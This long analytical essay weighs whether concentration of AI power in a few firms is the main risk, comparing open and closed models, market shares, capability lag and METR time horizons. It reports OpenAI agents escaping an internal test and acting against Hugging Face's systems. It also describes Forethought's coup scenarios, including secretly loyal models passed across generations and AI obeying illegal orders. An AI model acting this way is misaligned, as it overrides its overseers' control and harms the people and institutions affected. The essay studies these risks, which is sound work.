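# Is concentration of AI in a few firms the main risk to society, and what would openness and transparency change?

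## The claim, its supporters and the terms needed to judge it

In June 2026 Clément Delangue argued that the biggest risk in artificial intelligence is the concentration of power, capabilities and wealth, and that open science and open source are the answer. Delangue runs Hugging Face, whose website is the most widely used for sharing AI models. His claim is part of a long dispute over who should hold the technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models on their own servers and sell access to them. Other developers, including Nvidia and several Chinese firms, publish models that anyone can download.

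Delangue has held his view for years. *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023), a history of the industry's turn towards secrecy, quotes him calling concentration of power "the main risk for AI today". In September 2026 he presented a variant of this view to the United Nations Security Council, according to *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026): "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI." By asymmetry he meant that attackers may have better AI than defenders, a handful of firms better AI than all other organisations and people, and one or two states better AI than the remaining countries. This complaint is wider than concentration, because attackers could have better AI than defenders even in a market with a thousand suppliers.

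The claim is easier to test as three statements:

1. Concentration is the leading risk from advanced AI, ahead of misuse, loss of human control over AI systems, and domination by authoritarian states.
2. Publishing models spreads power.
3. Openness and transparency put defenders on a level with attackers.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. Concentration could be the worst danger and publication still a poor remedy, if power comes more from owning data centres and having customers than from owning a model. Publication could also spread power widely but do more harm than good, if it mostly spreads the ability to attack. The word "biggest" is also ambiguous. It could mean the most likely risk, the one with the worst possible outcome, or the one that contributes to the others, and it is unclear from Delangue's statements which he means.

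### What a model is, and two ways to get one

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. It calculates these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which it multiplies and adds. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are random too. The developer's computers then run the model on an enormous collection of text and compute a penalty for each prediction. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed. It is 3.9 when p = 0.02 and 0.7 when p = 0.5. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the penalty, then moves every weight a tiny step that way. After trillions of predictions, the model predicts well. Later rounds of training reward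 helpful answers and finished tasks, and train the model to refuse requests the developer judges dangerous. These refusals, together with filters that screen requests and answers, are the model's guardrails.

All this takes compute, meaning chips and computing time. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, take a great deal of it. But the resulting model is a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run it.

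Most people rent access to a model by sending text over the internet to the developer's machines, which run the model and return an answer. The developer keeps the weights, sees the requests, sets the price, and can refuse requests, alter the model or close the account. Someone who downloads a model copies the weights onto their own machines. Their requests can stay on those machines, nobody can recall the copy, and they can train it further, including to remove its refusals. They also have to pay for the hardware. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, makes a 1,000-gigabyte file, which fits on a drive from an ordinary shop but takes far more memory to run than an ordinary computer has. People without the hardware can rent a published model from any cloud company that offers it, and switch to another if the price goes up.

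The difference between renting a model and running one yourself mattered to Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long series of actions on their own) escaped an internal test and took about 17,600 actions against its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the defenders first sent the attack logs to rented frontier models. The providers' guardrails blocked the logs because real attack commands look the same whether an intruder or an investigator submits them. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no attacker data or credentials left the company.

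This is good evidence that renting access to a model has a drawback. It is weaker evidence for publishing weights, since a provider could also have cleared Hugging Face's security team in advance, and the disclosure states that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Keeping the weights private also did not contain OpenAI's agents, which got out during internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the firm. Internal deployment often begins before any public release.

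Between full publication and none there are several arrangements:

| Kind of release | What outsiders get | Who controls use |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Answers, through the developer's service | The developer |
| Gated access | A capable model, for vetted users only or for them first | The developer, by choosing the users |
| Open-weight model | Weights to download, run and modify; training data and code may stay private | Anyone with a copy and enough compute |
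| Open-source model | Weights, code, and enough information about the data to study and rebuild the model | Anyone with a copy and enough compute |

The boundaries between these categories are not perfectly sharp. Delangue told TIME that developers on Hugging Face can share a model with only a chosen group, for instance for research. People also use the terms in the last two rows interchangeably. Stanciuc calls GLM-5.2 open-source, while Hugging Face calls it open-weight. The difference matters for Delangue's remedy because open science, meaning work that others can check and repeat, requires the data and the method, which are not included when someone downloads the weights.

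### Openness without transparency, and the reverse

Openness means giving outsiders things such as a model's weights, code or data, while transparency means giving them information about a model or a firm, but not the model itself. The GLM-5.2 download by itself gave Hugging Face's team openness without transparency, because the team had every weight but could not tell from them which texts Z.ai had trained on or what tests it had run before release. Hugging Face's incident disclosure provided transparency without openness. In it, the company described how the intruder got in (through a malicious dataset), what the intruder reached and how staff responded, but did not release a model.

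Delangue's arguments draw on both openness and transparency, and he sometimes uses an argument for one to support the other. He told TIME that regulators cannot regulate something they have no transparency into. That is a fair point, but a law requiring firms to report their tests to a regulator would address it even if they released no model weights. At the Security Council, he called for mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, which is also a demand for transparency.

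The two also differ in how easily a government can reverse them. A legislature can repeal a disclosure rule that turns out badly, but it cannot delete a published model from every private drive it has been copied to. Disputes over publication therefore usually concern marginal risk, which is the harm a released model adds beyond what people could already do with textbooks, search engines or the models already in circulation. They also concern the offence–defence balance, which is whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. A model that helps attackers considerably can still be worth publishing if it helps defenders more.

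### Concentration of what?

In this debate, concentration can mean that a few actors hold capability, market share or political power. All three are often concentrated together, but one can be concentrated without the others.

A firm that trains the world's best model but uses it only in its own offices has concentrated capability without any sales. The market can also be concentrated while capability is evenly spread. Suppose five firms have models that score between 78 and 80 on the same test, and one of them makes 70 per cent of all sales because its assistant comes installed on most phones. A regulator who looked only at test scores would see healthy competition. Political power does not require a technical lead or a market share. A ministry that downloads a publicly available model and uses it to watch its citizens has neither. Market share also does not guarantee political power, since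 a company could sell nine-tenths of a country's AI and still lose in that country's courts.

Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reports that more than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models from many makers. The same post announces that Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, has agreed to buy the platform for $12.93 billion. The deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the site would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's chips. Even if Nvidia keeps that promise, the deal would leave capability as widely spread as before but make the market more concentrated, because a single chip company would own the main library of free models.

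Figures about money need the same care. OpenAI and Anthropic took over 60 per cent of the venture capital committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to the PitchBook data in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). This share reflects what investors expect, and it leaves out Google and Meta, which are not startups, and every Chinese developer.

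Publishing weights most directly affects capability. How far it evens out capability between firms depends on the capability lag, the time the best open-weight models take to match what the best closed models could already do. If the lag is six months, the leading firms keep a six-month head start however much others publish. Whether that is long enough to lock in customers or political influence is a separate question. Compute is the other limit. Lambert (2026) argues in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that the long-term benefit of open models, intelligence as a cheap commodity, is very far off while compute is so scarce.

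### OpenAI's founding argument

Before Delangue, OpenAI argued that AI is safer with many holders than with one. When Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded the organisation in December 2015, Musk and Altman argued that the best protection against misuse of AI was to put it in as many hands as possible. They reasoned that most people mean well and, with AI of their own, could check the few who do not. They worried more about a single holder with a far stronger system than anyone else's. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its founding announcement, which Harrison and colleagues quote, encouraged researchers to publish papers and code and promised to share any patents with the world.

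It closed by degrees. The charter of April 2018 committed OpenAI to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and in the same document the organisation said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it called the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, too dangerous to release at once, and let it out in stages until November. Costs were rising meanwhile. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017 and $120 million over 2019 and 2020, and in July 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft, half of it in credits for Microsoft's own cloud. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. (It published open-weight models again in 2025, though not its strongest.)

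Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, said of the company's earlier policy of openness, "We were wrong." He argued that if AI is going to be extremely potent, publishing it makes no sense. The founders had also expected potent AI, but they favoured openness because they pictured many systems of similar strength holding each other in check. Sutskever's argument holds only if one bad holder of a very potent system could do damage that the others could not prevent or repair. The disagreement is therefore about the offence–defence balance. His change of mind is not strong evidence on that point, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to close either way. Sutskever acknowledged this, remarking that the field was competitive and that GPT-4 had not been easy to develop.

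### The camps and what they sell

Nearly every party to the dispute sells something whose value depends on the outcome, so a leader's stated belief is weak evidence by itself, though it is stronger when it goes against the leader's own interests.

Hugging Face makes its money from open models. Its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million by July 2026, according to Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), in *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI*, and it now has a sale to complete. Nvidia's then chief, Huang, co-wrote an open letter in favour of open weights in July. The company wants many buyers for its chips, and Lambert identifies its interest as avoiding dependence on a few large customers who could design their own. Huang has since resigned, and Lambert thinks Nvidia's funding for open models will very likely end. Meta, whose chief Mark Zuckerberg warned of concentrated control in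 an August essay, has struggled to keep up with its closed rivals and has less to lose from giving models away. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI matters, but objects that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

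Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software firms Databricks and Perplexity, takes a more cautious position. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026), he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, rejects "openness at all costs", and calls for a research commons with the resources to compete. Both his firms build products on AI models, so they benefit when good models are cheap.

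The closed developers sell access, and a free model of similar quality undercuts their price. Even so, Altman, for OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, for Anthropic, both warned the Security Council about concentration, alongside biological weapons and loss of control, according to Open Magazine's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Urge AI Safeguards at UN* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". They disagree with Delangue about the remedy, and Amodei's reply to him depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access.

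Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, puts catastrophic risk and loss of control first. He asked the UN Security Council for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, wants governments to pause advanced AI development altogether. Neither man represents a company that sells AI models, but licensing could still benefit the largest firms, which can best afford to comply.

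Others mainly fear that an authoritarian state will take the lead in AI. The Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese firms that use distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. American developers of closed models stand to gain from that policy, and Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distillation.

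## Measuring how concentrated frontier AI is

How concentrated frontier AI looks depends on the measure. Three companies receive most of the money that American businesses spend on language models. But on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models through one account, most of the popular models are ones anyone can download. Neither measure covers who owns the chips or what the leading firms have built but not yet released. Testing Delangue's claim therefore requires at least four measures: share of paid use, share of compute and capital spending, the capability lag, and the gap between released and unreleased models.

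### Shares of paid use

Advocates of open models often cite an estimate that three providers account for 88 per cent of enterprise use. Hrant Kostanyan uses it in *Open-weight AI* (2026), a World Economic Forum article, to argue that a handful of firms can set prices and dictate terms. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an AI company that signed an open letter in favour of open weights in July. He correctly describes the figure as an estimate of US enterprises' production use through APIs (the connections a company's software uses to send requests to a model) and credits it to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. The forum's one-line description of the article omits "US", which makes the figure sound global.

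Menlo's December 2025 report, *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put Anthropic's share of spending at 40 per cent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21. Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller providers shared the other 12. Menlo and an independent research firm surveyed 495 US decision-makers that November, all at companies already using AI. Respondents estimated how much of their AI work ran on each model, rather than reporting invoiced amounts. Menlo weighted the answers by company size, compared them with published accounts where it could, and treated the result as a share of spending. Menlo also owns part of Anthropic, the company it ranks first. Its report marks the investment with an asterisk, and TechBriefly (2025) reports that Menlo invested over several rounds.

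The Herfindahl index turns such a list of shares into one number. Square each firm's percentage share and add up the results, so that one large firm counts for more than several small ones with the same total. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. For Menlo's shares:

- Anthropic: 40² = 1,600
- OpenAI: 27² = 729
- Google: 21² = 441
- Total for the three: 2,770

The other 12 per cent adds little to the index. If one firm held all of it, it would add 144, for a total of 2,914. Twelve firms with 1 per cent each would add only 12. Either way, the index is far above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the American antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which here is about 3.6.

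Other samples give a different leader. Menlo's earlier survey, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025), measured usage and had fewer respondents. Langfuse (2025), which sells developers a tool for monitoring AI applications, counted requests passing through its own cloud. The venture firm a16z, an OpenAI investor, surveyed 100 chief information officers at very large companies and found that OpenAI had about 56 per cent of spending. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* gives the shares those officers expected for 2026.

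| Source | Sample | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All three | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, July 2025 | 150 technical decision-makers | 32% | 25% | 20% | 77% | 2,049 |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | Requests from over 20,000 organisations | 7.3% | 55.3% | 13.1% | 75.7% | 3,283 |
| Tully and colleagues, December 2025 | 495 US decision-makers | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% | 2,770 |
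| EMARKETER, projection for 2026 | 100 chief information officers | 18% | 53% | 18% | 89% | 3,457 |

In every sample, the three firms together hold at least three-quarters of the market. However, Anthropic's share ranges from 7 to 40 per cent, and each of the two venture firms finds that a company it has backed has the largest share. The combined share is therefore safer to quote than any single firm's share.

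The combined share and the index are also worth tracking separately, because they can move differently. In Menlo's figures for 2023, OpenAI had 50 per cent, Anthropic 12 and Google 7. Their combined share was 69 per cent, and the squares of their shares added up to 2,693, before counting any other firm. By the end of 2025 the three had gained 19 points between them, but the index had changed little and may have fallen, because OpenAI had lost nearly half its share. Other firms were finding it harder to sell to enterprises, yet the largest seller was less secure than before. The same surveys could therefore alarm an adviser worried about barriers to entry and reassure one worried about a single dominant supplier.

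None of these samples covers people who use ChatGPT or another assistant at home, and Menlo's leaves out buyers outside the United States, including those in China.

### Why OpenRouter looks so different

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese developers built seven of those eight. The ranking is by tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. On 3 August the Chinese developer DeepSeek also overtook Google, which had led in weekly requests for 51 weeks. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, campaigns for open source, but these figures are OpenRouter's own counts.

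In Menlo's survey nine months earlier, open models had 11 per cent of enterprise use, down from 19 per cent a year before, and Chinese open models had about 1 per cent. Some of the difference may be real growth since then, but much of it probably comes from who uses OpenRouter. Its figures, which Mozilla labels "routed traffic only", leave out people typing into ChatGPT, as well as companies such as a bank that has a contract with Anthropic or buys OpenAI's models through its usual cloud company. OpenRouter's customers are largely start-ups and independent developers, who can switch models by changing a line of code and have good reason to look for a low price.

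Counting tokens instead of money also favours cheaper models. Mozilla puts the best open model's price at 60 per cent of the closed leader's. If open models at that price handled half of all tokens, and closed models at the leader's price handled the rest, open models would account for 37.5 per cent of spending (0.6 ÷ 1.6). A ranking of models can't be read as a ranking of companies, because several hosts can serve the same open model and its developer may earn nothing from most of that traffic.

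Evidence from outside OpenRouter also suggests that open models are widely used. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that by August 2026 Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was handling over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API had carried in late March. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79 per cent used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, which Mozilla attributes more to poor tooling than to weak capability. Developers seem to have real alternatives to the three big providers, but large companies have been slow to pay for them.

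### Compute and capital spending

Cloud companies tell investors how much they spend on buildings and equipment but seldom say how many AI chips they own or who rents them, so analysts often use capital spending as a substitute. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, a study of conflicting estimates of the industry's income, counts $690 billion of disclosed capital spending by the hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest cloud data centres. That is five to seven times the AI sales that vendors have disclosed worldwide, which the study puts at $100–135 billion a year. Very few organisations can invest on that scale so far ahead of revenue.

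Capital spending is a rough guide to who controls AI. The same data centres run online shops and office software, and a hyperscaler rents many of its chips to other firms, including AI developers that compete with it. Capital spending figures always count a rented chip towards the owner's share. This is appropriate for measuring bargaining power, because the owner can raise the rent or end the lease, but not for measuring capability, because the tenant decides what to train.

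Another approach is to compare the compute used to train particular models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that training took 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese firm Moonshot released in January 2026, is 5.8 × 10²⁴. So Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi, and GPT-5 about 11 times as much. Yet on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, Kimi got 148.2, Grok 147.4 and GPT-5 150.0.

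Within about six months, a firm with far less training compute had come close to both models. Shares of compute therefore overstate how concentrated capability is, at least for users who can wait. The comparison covers only the training of the model itself, not the experiments beforehand or the chips needed to serve millions of customers, and open-weight developers need chips too. Epoch labels the Grok and GPT-5 figures speculative and gives none for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from early 2026, so this measure is weakest for the newest frontier models.

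### How far open-weight models trail

The capability lag is how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's current score on a test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. A government agency that refuses to run Chinese models therefore faces a lag almost twice as long.

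The measured lag between open models and the frontier depends on the date chosen. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, because Kimi's score is fixed, and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. Open models are therefore closest to the frontier when they are released. If a new leading open model came out every 120 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would rise from 64 to 184 days, then fall back with the next release. It would average 124 days, or about four months.

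Four months is also Epoch's average for the period since January 2026. Epoch's earlier estimate was three months, and Mozilla, fitting its own trend lines to other data, gets 4.4 months. The three estimates agree well, but each is less exact than it looks. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index. GPT-5.1 scored 149.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5, both released in November 2025, which suggests a lag of around five months. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the bottom of that range more than eight months before Kimi came out, while GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi, falls short of the top. The errors for different models probably move together to some extent, so the real uncertainty should be smaller than this comparison implies.

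The measured gap also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by 4–6 months on the public ones and 8–10 months on those whose questions are private. Public questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to familiar tests. If open-weight developers do more of this, or depend on it more, then most published estimates understate their lag because they rely on public indices.

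The trend also depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks Artificial Analysis's main index and shows open-source AI's lag falling from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended that decline in a straight line to zero, which gave the date in its title. Dborin didn't believe the forecast, because when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found a lag of 93 days using a related index.

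### Converting the lag into capability

To judge how much more the leading model can do than one that lags it by some number of months, a buyer or regulator needs to know how fast the frontier is moving. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this with time horizons. It gives models a range of tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

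If the leader's horizon doubles every D months, then over L months it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). An open model with a lag of L months stands where the leader stood L months ago, so the leader can now handle tasks longer by that factor:

capability ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla estimated that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, and that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. These estimates imply that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). If the best closed model succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks, the best open model would succeed on 50% of tasks that take about 7 hours.

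In November 2026 METR published a faster doubling time of 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that rate, the same 4.4-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(4.4 ÷ 3.6), or about 2.3, which is a third more than before.

| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 5.5 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
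| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro at release) | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December) | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4.4 months (Mozilla's estimate) | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 177 days (Amazon Ergo on 3 December) | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 9 months (middle of the private-benchmark range) | 3.1 | 5.7 |

Open-weight developers would have to cut their lag from 4.4 months to 2.9 to hold the ratio at 1.7 with the faster doubling time. Open models are therefore no further behind in months than they were last year, even though the gap has widened as a ratio. An adviser who reads either claim needs the doubling time to interpret it.

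Mozilla estimated that open models' horizons were doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5 months. At those rates, open models would have caught up in about eleven months. METR's newer estimate for the frontier is 3.6 months, which would slowly widen the gap if open models kept to Mozilla's rate. But METR used different tasks, and the difference between 3.6 and 3.9 months is too small to show which way the gap is moving.

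The doubling time behind these ratios is fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent. A change of that size would put the ratio of 2.3 between 2.2 and 2.6. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The ratio is therefore more reliable than any statement about 7-hour or 12-hour tasks.

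Equal ratios in task length also don't always mean equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The distortion is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, well below the horizons of today's leading models, so it affects comparisons with past years more than comparisons between current models.

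The most serious objection is that the tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If horizons in ordinary work double more slowly, the leader's practical advantage is smaller than the table suggests.

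### What the firms have not released

All the estimates so far use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, partly because METR lacks the staff to test every public release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were experimental, so a chart of publicly available models would not have included them.

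An internal lead adds to the lag for everyone outside the firm. If Anthropic had used a model with Fable 5.1's abilities internally for 60 days before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on 3 December would be 153 days instead of 93, and at METR's doubling time the ratio would be 2.6 instead of 1.8. The gap between Anthropic and the public would grow, but the gap between Anthropic and Moonshot might not, because Moonshot presumably has unreleased models too.

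The best public evidence on the size of these leads comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the speed-up. If that is right, a lead of a given number of weeks now means a larger gap in capability than it used to.

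Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) noticed that what remained of METR's chart shows two unreleased models with the same dates as public ones and scores 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the chart's rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress, which would raise Kimi's ratio only from 1.8 to 2.1. But dprkay takes these to be variants of models already on sale, so the gap is weak evidence about a new generation that the firm has not yet released in any form. The size of the largest unreleased lead at any company remains unknown, and rules on reporting internal deployment are directly relevant to measuring it.

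### Which layers are in few hands

AI is most concentrated in chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training. *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, published in October 2026 by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center, found that both remain concentrated and that working alternatives exist everywhere else in the industry. The paper drew on 36 interviews with people building or studying those alternatives, who have reason to be optimistic about them, and an alternative can work without having many users. The finding about chips and training is more persuasive because it came from people looking for evidence of the opposite. The scale of capital spending also suggests that these two areas are concentrated.

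Somewhat more companies have frontier capability. On Epoch's index in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158 and the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored 157, 156 and 155, differences well within the margins of error. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, likewise counted four substantive providers of closed models. On 1 September, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index that Mozilla cites were closed and the next four were open. So about four American companies have the most capable released models at any time, and several Chinese firms reach the same level a few months later and publish their models. How long the four companies keep each lead is fairly well known for released models but almost unknown for unreleased ones.

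AI sales to large American companies are more concentrated than AI capability. Meta had a model near the top of Epoch's index in spring 2026, but Menlo's survey a few months earlier had put it among the providers that together had 12 per cent of enterprise use. Good scores have not been enough to win these customers, which suggests that publishing weights may not make the market less concentrated on its own.

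Developers who choose their own models use a wide range of them, and most of the popular ones are Chinese. However, larger companies are buying the platforms through which developers get these models. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, and Mozilla reports that the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy OpenRouter.

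## Tracing how control of leading models could become power over others

A lead in AI becomes political power only if several other things happen, often in a particular order. Having one of the best models does not by itself let a firm tax people, arrest them or send them to war. If we list these conditions in order, we can check which ones hold today and which ones someone could still prevent.

An adviser could also put a probability on each condition and multiply. If a route to power has five conditions, each with a 50 per cent chance, the product is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. But such conditions tend to occur together. A firm whose AI can replace its engineers, for instance, is also more likely to have a long lead over its rivals. If the first condition has a 50 per cent chance, and each later one has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones hold, the product is about 20 per cent. These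 numbers are invented, but they show how treating linked conditions as independent can make a real danger look negligible. A vivid story makes a danger seem more likely than it is, because readers forget that every added detail also has to come true. For most of the conditions here, the evidence is too thin to estimate a probability, and it is more useful to ask whether each one holds now.

### Coups with few human helpers

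Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways in which AI could help a very small group overthrow a government. They start from the premise that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse, leak the plan or strike. They then ask how AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking would affect that need for cooperation.

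One possibility is that a single leader takes power using AI systems that obey them even when an order is illegal. The systems would have to be able to do the work of soldiers and officials, and institutions would have to replace people with them. This obedience can arise without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first if they conflict. In some situations, the robots then carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused. Strikes also lose their force when the economy can run without the strikers, and the new ruler can replace even the people who supported the coup.

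The first two conditions do not hold today, since no army or civil service can run without people. Slow adoption could keep it that way for a long time. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that how quickly AI has effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious but thinks competition could rush them. Slow adoption seems more likely in armies and ministries, which change slowly, than in AI developers, which already use their own models for much of their research. So if a loyal AI workforce appears soon, it will probably be inside an AI company.

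Forethought's second worry, hidden loyalties, starts there. A chief executive whose engineers are mostly obedient AI systems could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. With human engineers, he would need many accomplices, any of whom could report him. The loyal model could then help build its successor and pass the loyalty on through later models. A military could eventually buy one of them without knowing about the loyalty, believing the system to be law-abiding.

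For this to work, the loyalty has to survive later rounds of training, go undetected in the buyer's tests and reach systems that control something important. Forethought notes that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But those experiments don't show that a hidden goal could pass through several generations of models and then lead one to take part in a coup, which is much harder to arrange.

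The remaining possibility is exclusive access to capabilities that would decide a struggle for power. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a human expert. Each copy could work around the clock, about five times the hours of a full-time employee, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. The estimate assumes that AI will need only as much computation as the human brain. If it needs a hundred times as much, the range falls to 50 to 500 million workers, still far more than the 130,000 people the Manhattan Project employed at its peak.

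A leader with sole use of such a workforce could hack into a military's automated systems, or develop weapons without human staff who might blow the whistle. The leader might not have to defeat the whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

This condition comes closest to holding today in hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and at first only a small number of trusted partners could use it. That is short of Forethought's threshold, and the partners were using the model for defence, but a few people still had an offensive cyber capability that almost nobody else had.

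### Several firms, and the state's monopoly of force

Concentration between AI projects is how far one project leads the rest, and concentration within a project is how few people control its best systems. If the four or so American companies at the frontier stay roughly level, it is hard to see how one of them could overpower the others. But competition does little to prevent concentration within a project. Four companies could have equally good models while each chief executive had sole use of their company's strongest unreleased model.

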